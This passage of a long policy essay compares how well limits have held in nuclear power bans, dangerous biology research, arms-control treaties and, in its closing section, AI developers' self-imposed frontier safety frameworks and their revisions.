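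An eight-year delay may be very useful if people learn something in that time, but less so if the legislature then makes the same decision with the same information. Austria's ban held for seven years despite pressure to start the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and then the Chernobyl accident ended the debate. Delay can also make a decision permanent, as it may in Germany, where each year of demolition makes a restart more expensive.

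Delay also does harm if the limit is mistaken. The IWH, a German economic institute, estimated that wholesale electricity prices would have been 1 to 8 percent lower from mid-April to the end of 2023 if the last three reactors had kept running, according to Berliner Zeitung. The institute did not estimate the net cost of closing them, which would also depend on fuel, maintenance and safety work.

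A limit that is hard to get around is also hard to correct if it turns out to be a mistake. The Austrian act names the physical process, fission, and lets no minister grant exemptions for power plants, so a government can't easily get around it. For the same reason, it would block a reactor that really was safe. Hofer's argument resembles that of Schelling's smoker after someone has developed a harmless tobacco. Jürgen Czernohorszky, Vienna's climate councillor, says small reactors are untested and carry safety risks. Even if Hofer is right about the new designs, he will need two-thirds of the Nationalrat to agree with him.

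## Why have some limits on dangerous biology held while others kept changing?

Like Austria's ban on fission plants, Britain's limit on embryo research leaves officials little to interpret. Since 1990, British law has forbidden keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Over the same period, governments have missed four deadlines for destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus. The United States has changed its rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous at least six times since 2012. Biologists have also agreed among themselves on limits that have no legal force.

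### Two pauses that scientists called themselves

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories appear to have complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger.

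The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. Universities had to follow them to receive NIH grants, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. The guidelines banned some experiments and confined others to specialised laboratories. NIH began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only local approval.

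There was commercial pressure to loosen the rules. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that bacteria could make human insulin. But the evidence also supported looser rules. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened bacteria in common use were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and laboratories went on to run many thousands of experiments without a known outbreak. In the terms of the worked example, the estimated harm fell while the benefit rose, so even the cautious government of year 0 would have wanted looser rules. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to write controls into law, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. A law would probably have kept the strict rules of 1976 in force for longer, with little gain in safety.

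The guidelines still apply, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and has fewer rules for low-risk work. The policy would also cover privately funded research at any institution that takes NIH money. Universities now send NIH annual updates on their safety committees. Under the proposal, they would instead need NIH to approve a written assurance every four years, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Comments closed on 19 October.

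Scientists also paused some research on H5N1 bird flu. In late 2011 the public learned that laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had made the virus able to spread between mammals. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the heads of both laboratories, announced a 60-day halt to work on transmission. They extended it while governments and the World Health Organization discussed safety conditions, and ended it in January 2013. The American government issued its own funding rules for such work the next month.

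Anthony Fauci led the NIH institute that had funded both laboratories. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) quotes a 2012 article in which Fauci defended the view that the benefits of such experiments outweighed the risks and warned that a long debate could delay valuable work. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who wants the research stopped, objects that nobody had yet compared the risks with the benefits.

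Both pauses lasted as long as the scientists intended, or longer. The fields were small enough for everyone to know who was doing what, and nobody had to give up the work for good. The scientists bound by the pauses could end them whenever they liked. Such an agreement can give a funder or government time to write a rule, but neither case tested whether it could last for decades.

### American rules on enhanced pathogens

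Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is routine, and the American rules cover the work that might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. Presidents and agencies have written most of these rules as conditions on federal funding.

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Federal laboratories had recently had accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. NIH decided which projects the pause covered. Its director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had then exempted 10 of them.

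The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a review framework. The framework also replaced the department's rules for H5N1, according to the *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR. An agency had to refer a project to a departmental review group if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. The group's recommendation was not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

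Only four projects reached the group, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. The group accepted two with changes, and Fauci's institute funded them in 2019. The group found the enhancement work in the other two unacceptable as proposed. The institute left that work out of the project it had referred in 2019 and funded no part of the one it referred in 2024.

The funder followed the advice every time, so the framework's main weakness lay in the referrals. NIH, which funds the research and wants it to succeed, decided which projects the review group would see. GAO concluded in 2023 that the framework's wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, and asked the department to define "reasonably anticipated". There may have been only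 four referrals because scientists rarely propose such work, but outsiders could not check. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the department still did not consistently disclose how it weighed the risks or how many projects involved these pathogens.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes its two categories, one for research that people could misuse and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy also barred funding for either kind in seven countries, including China and Russia. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to pause dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the policy. NIH withdrew its instructions, although universities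 had already written procedures to comply with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Institutions whose preparations are wasted have less reason to prepare early for the next policy.

Under the 2025 order, NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest, according to a summary by the University of Maine. Grantees had to review their own projects. Press reports that summer said dozens of projects had been suspended. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but the policy came more than ten months late.

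### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for any project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct agent. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

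A project counts as "potential" dangerous research if experts would expect it to produce one of these outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". A new independent third-party body must review such projects to check that they stay outside the banned class. The policy sets no percentages, so if experts saw a 10 percent chance that a project would make a virus more transmissible, one official could call that a substantial risk and refuse funding, while another could call it non-trivial and send the project to review. A footnote also tells officials to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm, so even the banned class depends partly on judgement.

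ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the policy a "single, clear standard," but many scientists disagree. Wain-Hobson (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology's complaint that the distinction between the two classes is ambiguous, though he welcomes the policy and thinks no list could cover every case. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the wording would cause confusion. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria. The earlier rules relied more on lists of named agents, which are easier to apply but don't cover anything new.

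Referrals no longer depend only on the funder. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls into either class, and their institution must check. When scientists state that a project falls into neither class, the review body may audit up to a quarter of those statements. A scientist or university that violates the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, so many will probably refer doubtful projects, and the new body is likely to see far more than four projects.

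The body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and it only makes recommendations. It must publish its members' names and report every year, but the policy sets no fixed terms for them and gives the body no budget of its own. Department heads can also ask for a faster review if the work would help in a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

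NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. The policy also mentions 180 days for agencies' internal guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, showed no NIH guidance on the policy on 24 November, and the projects NIH had flagged were still on hold. The pause ends only once both the guidance and the review body are in place, so delay keeps the strictest rule in force, as it does with California's ban on new reactors. Delay over Dodd-Frank's pay rules had the opposite effect, leaving bankers free of them.

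A policy that works through grants can hardly reach a company that takes no federal money. According to the July policy, stopping all dangerous work would require a statute. One bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board that would have to approve high-risk projects before agencies could fund them. After the rulings of June 2026, a president could probably dismiss the members of such a board at will.

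### Britain's 14 days

Britain's limit on embryo research came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984, six years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. It chose 14 days because that is about when an embryo forms the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's axis. Warnock thought the exact number of days mattered less than having a fixed limit that everybody could count.

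Parliament put the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, after the House of Commons had voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The act created a licensing authority, which approves each project and inspects laboratories. The authority has a lot of discretion over which research to permit, but it cannot license anyone to go past the limit, and a scientist who does so risks up to ten years in prison. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, weakened the Glass-Steagall Act for years by reinterpreting the word "principally".

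But the limit was hardly tested in its first 26 years, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for anything close to 14 days. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept them alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

Pressure to extend the limit has grown since then. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The Dutch government's health council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's licensing authority did the same in 2024, though only Parliament can change the British limit. Supporters point out that many miscarriages and birth defects originate in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists have few ways of studying. Critics reply that a limit never restrained anyone if it moves as soon as researchers reach it. Warnock's committee chose 14 days as a compromise for its time,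 so moving the limit is not obviously a betrayal.

Parliament has loosened other parts of the same law. It widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001 and allowed some human-animal hybrid embryos in 2008. In 2015 the Commons voted 382 to 128 to let doctors replace faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, in an egg or embryo. The law had previously banned this in treatment. Families with mitochondrial disease and the charities that represent them had campaigned for the change, but no comparable group of patients was asking Parliament to extend the 14-day limit on growing embryos in the lab.

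Scientists may also get around the limit without changing it. They can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos but fall outside the law's definition, so the 14-day limit does not apply. British researchers adopted a voluntary code for this work in 2024. If these structures become good enough to replace embryos, the limit may remain law while most of the research it was meant to restrain uses them instead.

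### The last smallpox virus

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two years earlier, the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and killed a woman. Countries gradually destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two laboratories officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO's experts proposed destroying these stocks too, first by the end of 1993 and then by June 1995. The Assembly set a deadline of June 1999, but in 1999 it postponed destruction to the end of 2002, and in 2002 it allowed research to continue without a new deadline. It discussed the question again in 2007, 2011 and 2014 without setting a date.

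The pressure to keep the smallpox virus came from governments that feared an enemy had a hidden stock and wanted drugs and vaccines tested against the real virus. Hardly any company had a stake in keeping it. The research produced results, including a drug that American regulators approved in 2018. Opponents of further delay in destroying the virus included many of the countries that had suffered from smallpox most recently. They argued that every extra year carried some risk of another escape.

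The World Health Assembly cannot force a member to destroy its smallpox virus, and the two countries that hold it, the United States and Russia, both wanted to keep it. Destruction is also irreversible, so waiting looks like the cautious choice each time a deadline for destruction approaches. The case for destruction may also have weakened, because a WHO advisory group concluded in 2015 that advances in synthetic biology made it impossible to rule out the virus's return.

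The rule that no other laboratory may hold the virus has lasted much better. A WHO committee must approve all research with it, and inspectors visit both laboratories regularly. The forgotten American vials found in 2014 were an accidental breach, and officials destroyed them. The rule requires only what the United States and Russia already want, since neither gains if a third country has the virus, whereas the destruction dates required them to give up their own stocks.

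### Legal form, clarity and money

| Limit | Where it was written | Who could change it | Who gained from loosening it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA pause, 1974 | Scientists' letter | The scientists | Researchers | Ended after seven months, as planned |
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | Conditions on grants | NIH | Researchers and a new industry | Relaxed from 1978 |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | Scientists' letter | The scientists | Researchers | Lasted a year instead of 60 days |
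| US rules on enhanced pathogens | White House and agency policy | Each administration | Researchers | Changed at least six times since 2012 |
| 14-day limit, 1990 | Statute | Parliament | Almost nobody before 2016, then researchers | Unchanged |
| Smallpox destruction dates | WHO experts' proposals and assembly resolutions | WHO's members | The two governments with stocks | Four dates missed |

Commercial pressure explains little about why some limits held and others changed. Only the DNA guidelines faced an industry with a lot to gain, and although they were loosened, the safety evidence would have justified much of that anyway. No one expected large profits from the smallpox virus or flu transmission studies, yet the limits on them were among the least stable.

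Clarity alone does not keep a limit in place either. A date is as clear as a number of days, and governments missed four dates. Clarity mainly makes a limit harder to weaken through interpretation. Similar American concerns about dangerous research led officials to stop 21 projects in 2014, refer only four in the years after 2017, and suspend dozens in 2025. The definitions differed, but much of the variation probably came from who was interpreting them. Britain's licensing authority has favoured a longer limit since 2024 but must still enforce the current, shorter one.

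Legal form best explains how often the rules changed. A president can replace a funding policy with a signature, and presidents of both parties have done so, but changing the 14-day limit takes a majority in Parliament. Since 1996 the US Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. The ban is a clause that expires every year with the budget, but Congress has kept renewing it, and a president cannot drop it alone. The clause also has organised religious supporters, so its legal form isn't the only reason it has survived. And a majority in Parliament wasn't hard to get for mitochondrial treatment once patients had asked for it.

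Frequent change did not always weaken the American rules. The 2017 change let paused work resume, but the changes in 2014, 2025 and 2026 tightened the limits. If Congress had passed a statute in 2017, it might have made the looser framework permanent. Even people who think the July policy is right have reason to worry about its form. It requires a review at least every four years, the first by July 2030, but a president who takes office in January 2029 could replace it on the first day.

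## How long do arms-control promises between states last?

A new American president can replace a research-funding policy on the first day, but leaving a treaty also changes what a foreign government will do. The treaty partner can build the same weapon in reply, send inspectors if the treaty provides for them, and publicly accuse a violator. These possible responses give a government more reason to keep its promise. A government that breaks its promise also cannot dismiss the treaty partner or cut the partner's budget.

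### What a treaty partner adds

Retaliation deters cheating only if the partner finds out soon enough. Suppose that two rivals each gain 3 a year while both keep a limit. A state that cheats in secret gains 5 a year until its rival notices. After that both build freely, and each gains 1 a year. If each state counts every year's gain at 90 percent of the value of the year before, keeping the limit is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, in total. Cheating is worth

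50 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ,

where n is the number of years before the rival notices. That comes to about 21 if detection takes three years and 31 if it takes seven, so only the slower detection makes cheating worthwhile. Inspections help by shortening the delay.

A treaty can rely on a threat of punishment that it doesn't spell out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, has no punishment clause. Koremenos (2014) contrasts it with the coffee-trade agreements of the 1960s, which set out penalties in detail, and argues that states may deliberately leave such clauses out and punish informally.

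A fixed end date weakens the threat of retaliation as that date approaches. In the final year of a treaty that both sides expect to lapse, a state that cheats has no future cooperation to lose. Fixed terms therefore work best when both sides expect a successor treaty.

### Why states ask for a way out

International law presumes that a state cannot leave a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it. Withdrawal clauses, which Helfer (2005) studied, allow a lawful exit. Most nuclear treaties let a state leave on three or six months' notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

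Some treaties would not exist without such a clause. Suppose a government sees an 80 percent chance that a missile limit will benefit it by 3 units and a 20 percent chance that the limit will harm it by 20 units, perhaps because a new enemy appears. The limit's expected value is (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 20) = −1.6, so the government refuses to sign. If it could leave in time to hold the loss to 5, the expected value would be (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 5) = +1.4, and it would sign. Deeper limits carry larger possible losses, so states have most reason to want an exit from the treaties that would restrain them most, although their rivals could use the same exit.

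The notice period gives other states time to respond. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

An entry-into-force condition protects states at the start of a treaty. The treaty binds nobody until enough countries, or certain named ones, have ratified it, so no state has to give up a weapon while a rival keeps it. But any named country can block the treaty by not ratifying it. By contrast, the ozone treaty's trade clause penalised countries for staying out.

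### Koremenos's sample

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' register of treaties, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that the typical agreement has an end date, as do more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which would let a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving. The book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that 96 percent of the agreements have some kind of flexibility.

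*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that states are more likely to choose a fixed term for an agreement when they are unsure how its benefits will change and when they are more averse to risk. They are less likely to do so when a fixed term would be more burdensome. The notice periods in withdrawal clauses also vary systematically, which suggests that negotiators think about them.

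An agreement can expire without having failed. Koremenos (2019) gives the example of coffee in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*. In 1962, Brazil wanted to lock in its large export quota, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent agreement would probably have been impossible, but a series of short ones lasted for decades, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent by 1983. She adds that a permanent treaty may survive because it is vague and demands little.

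These results are better evidence of how states write agreements than of whether states obey them. The sample also includes only agreements that took effect, so it cannot directly show how many deals failed because they offered no way to withdraw.

A five-year American-Soviet agreement of 1972 limiting long-range nuclear weapons led to a treaty signed in 1979. The U.S. Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly observed its limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986. The START treaty took effect in 1994 and expired in December 2009. Neither side could inspect the other's forces for more than a year, until New START took effect in February 2011.

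### Four nuclear treaties

| Treaty | Term | Exit | Inspection | What ended it or kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Indefinite | Six months' notice | Satellites only | The United States left in June 2002 to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Indefinite | Six months' notice | Site visits until 2001, satellites throughout | The United States left in August 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach |
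| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Three months' notice | Up to 18 site visits a year; none after March 2020 | The extended term ran out on 5 February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years from 1970, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months' notice | International inspectors in countries without nuclear weapons | In force; only North Korea has announced its departure |

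The missile-defence treaty limited each side's defences so that neither could hope to attack first and block the retaliation. It survived a serious breach by the Soviet Union, which built a banned radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty also survived an attempt to weaken it in 1985, when the Reagan administration announced that it could be read to permit tests of space-based defences and leading senators objected. But by 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. He gave notice of withdrawal that December.

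Ratifying the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without a vote. Members of the House sued, and a federal court dismissed the case. In 2023, Congress tried to prevent a similar withdrawal from NATO by barring a president from leaving without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has tested that law yet.

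The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019, after five years of accusations had not changed Russia's conduct. Withdrawal was the only form of retaliation left, but it also freed Russia from the ban. American officials also wanted such missiles to counter China, which had never joined the treaty.

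New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, almost six years before the treaty expired. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, while promising to respect the caps.

Accounts of what followed differ. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the two countries had no agreement on their arsenals, not even a tacit one. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the caps for a time, but the American government did not want to limit itself while China was building up its arsenal. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Moscow was still complaining in October that its offer of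 a further year had gone unanswered.

President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept equal limits, since it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

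The end date was probably not the only reason New START ended. Without one, the treaty would have remained formally in force with its inspections suspended, and Trump could have left on three months' notice, though he would have had to announce the withdrawal.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term and later became permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent from the start, but the states giving up the bomb did not yet know whether their neighbours would join or whether inspections would hurt their nuclear industries. Negotiators were still arguing about its duration after six years of talks, and they settled on 25 years followed by a conference to decide on extension. By 1995 the members had seen the treaty work, and they extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to complete a treaty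 banning nuclear tests by 1996. The other members gave up the bargaining power of a future expiry, and they had little recourse if the ban never took effect.

### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, 35 of them have. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

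Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. Russia remains a signatory and still runs its 32 stations in the treaty's monitoring network, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Chernenko's interview with Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect.

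The United States had stopped testing before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union announced a halt in October 1991. On 3 August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 for an amendment to a spending bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record, that barred funding in any year for tests outside the amendment's terms. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed the bill, which also funded a particle collider in his home state.

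The law imposed a nine-month pause. It then allowed up to 15 tests, mostly to improve the safety of existing weapons, and banned underground tests after 30 September 1996. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993 and kept it after China tested that October, so none of the 15 tests took place.

Opponents tried to loosen the limit. A 1995 defence bill included a programme of hydronuclear experiments, which release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and Senator James Exon tried to strike it, according to the Congressional Record. That August, Clinton committed the United States to a test ban that permitted no nuclear yield. In 1996, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed allowing tests after the cut-off date. The administration warned that this could derail the treaty talks, according to the Congressional Record, and the cut-off stayed.

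Under *Testing of nuclear weapons* in the U.S. Code, the ban on U.S. nuclear tests applies "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", and such a test lifts it. India tested in May 1998. On the plain words of the statute, the ban ended then, but the United States has still not tested.

Clinton also created a yearly check on the nuclear stockpile, which Congress wrote into law in 2002. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs a nuclear test to be sure. The secretaries of energy and defence must pass these assessments to the president unaltered. Testing remains ruled out until the experts report a need for it, and they have never publicly done so.

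### Trump's order and what followed

On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was hard to interpret because the Department of Energy tests the weapons, often without a nuclear explosion. Days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

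In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that the United States would return to nuclear testing, though not to huge atmospheric blasts, and that Trump would decide when. He accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, citing a 2.75-magnitude signal recorded in Kazakhstan. China denied it. Malay Mail's *US accuses China of secret nuclear blasts, to resume own testing* (2026) reported that a Washington research institute found no conclusive evidence in satellite images, and that Floyd's test-monitoring organisation detected nothing resembling a nuclear test. But Floyd said that his network can only detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Yeaw called the test-ban treaty "a fig leaf". Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that he later told a military symposium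 that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume testing.

By late 2026 the United States had not resumed nuclear testing. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts (NNSA, 2026).

### Why the moratorium outlasted ratified treaties

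The lack of ratification probably did not protect the moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing by informal agreement in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history. That halt had much the same legal form as the later one, but it lasted less than three years.

The military need for testing was greater in 1961, when both sides were still developing compact warheads for missiles. By 1992 the United States had conducted more than a thousand tests, far more than any other country. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) expected that new American tests would lead other countries to test and so give them a chance to catch up. In the terms of the worked example, the benefit of breaking the limit was small, and much of it would have gone to rivals. By contrast, the missile-defence and intermediate-range treaties blocked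 weapons that the United States wanted to build.

A low need to test explains China's restraint less well. China has conducted about 45 tests and is expanding its arsenal, so it probably has more to learn from testing than the United States does. If Yeaw is wrong that China tested in 2020, its restraint must owe more to how other states would probably respond.

Substitutes for nuclear testing also made a ban easier for the United States to accept. Clinton promised the weapons laboratories steady funding for supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the laboratory directors then accepted a complete ban on nuclear tests. The programme has since cost billions of dollars a year, so the people best placed to argue for testing have had a well-funded alternative, much as DuPont had substitutes for CFCs to sell.

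Reciprocity over nuclear testing has worked mainly among the large powers. Russia has warned that it would test if the United States did, and Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty organization's Preparatory Commission, fears a "domino effect", according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. But the United States did not resume testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998 or after any of North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017, although its own law allowed it to.

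The effect of stigma is harder to measure. In 1995, France ended a three-year pause in nuclear testing with a planned series of up to eight tests in the Pacific. Consumers boycotted French wine, rioters burned part of Tahiti's airport, and President Jacques Chirac stopped after six tests. France had also collected nearly all the data it wanted for its own simulations, so protest may have been only part of the reason.

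I think low need and good substitutes explain most of the American record, while reciprocity explains more of the Russian and Chinese records. If so, the moratorium is weakest where an official can claim that a rival is gaining from tests too small to detect. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected test site, but only once it is in force. In October 2026 the United States and China were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Visits that included their test sites could check some accusations without waiting for the nine ratifications the treaty still lacks.

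## Have AI companies kept the safety limits they set themselves?

Nobody else has much stake in enforcing a safety policy that a company writes for itself, whereas a government that signs an arms treaty has a partner with good reason to watch for breaches. Since 2023 about a dozen AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a company must have. Some laws now require large developers to publish one, but the companies still write most of the content themselves.

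### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels imitate the biosafety levels that biologists use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) put a model at level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Before training such a model, the company had to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal" them. Before releasing the model, the company had to have experts try to get dangerous help from it, and could release it only if they failed.

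A model can become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test whenever effective compute, roughly the computing power behind a model adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. A model that became capable enough to trigger the warning just after one test would not yet be dangerous at the next, because its effective compute would have grown only fourfold. If the safeguards were not ready by then, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

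Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, made the case for if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example was a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The tripwire might be a 10 percent chance of success for a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months. People who expect such a model soon and people who never expect one can agree on the commitment, because the sceptics expect it to require little more than testing. The commitment also gives testers something definite to test for and lets companies try out practices that regulators might later require.

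Karnofsky called the science immature and thought that no test could completely rule out a dangerous capability. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he worried that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. He therefore suggested escape clauses for a company whose less careful rival was close to building something more capable. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025, so he has a personal interest in how people judge its policy.

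### A tripwire that Anthropic could afford

Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 for models that it could no longer show were below the threshold, though it was not sure they had crossed it. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to misuse in this area. Both are judging their own work. Still, Anthropic acted on an ambiguous result when it could have argued for waiting. American bank regulators in the 1980s often failed to act in similar situations.

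Anthropic also narrowed the security standard about a week before it activated level 3. The original standard required protection against sophisticated insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the revised standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. It fits the definition of hollowing out because it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it, although few companies could stop a skilled employee who already has access.

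In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic had changed the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards. It said it no longer thought the abilities it had first specified required level 3 safeguards. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because, it said, rushing made the tests worse.

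In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. By March 2025 the company had added thresholds for more dangerous models, but it never clearly defined the safeguards that would go with them.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

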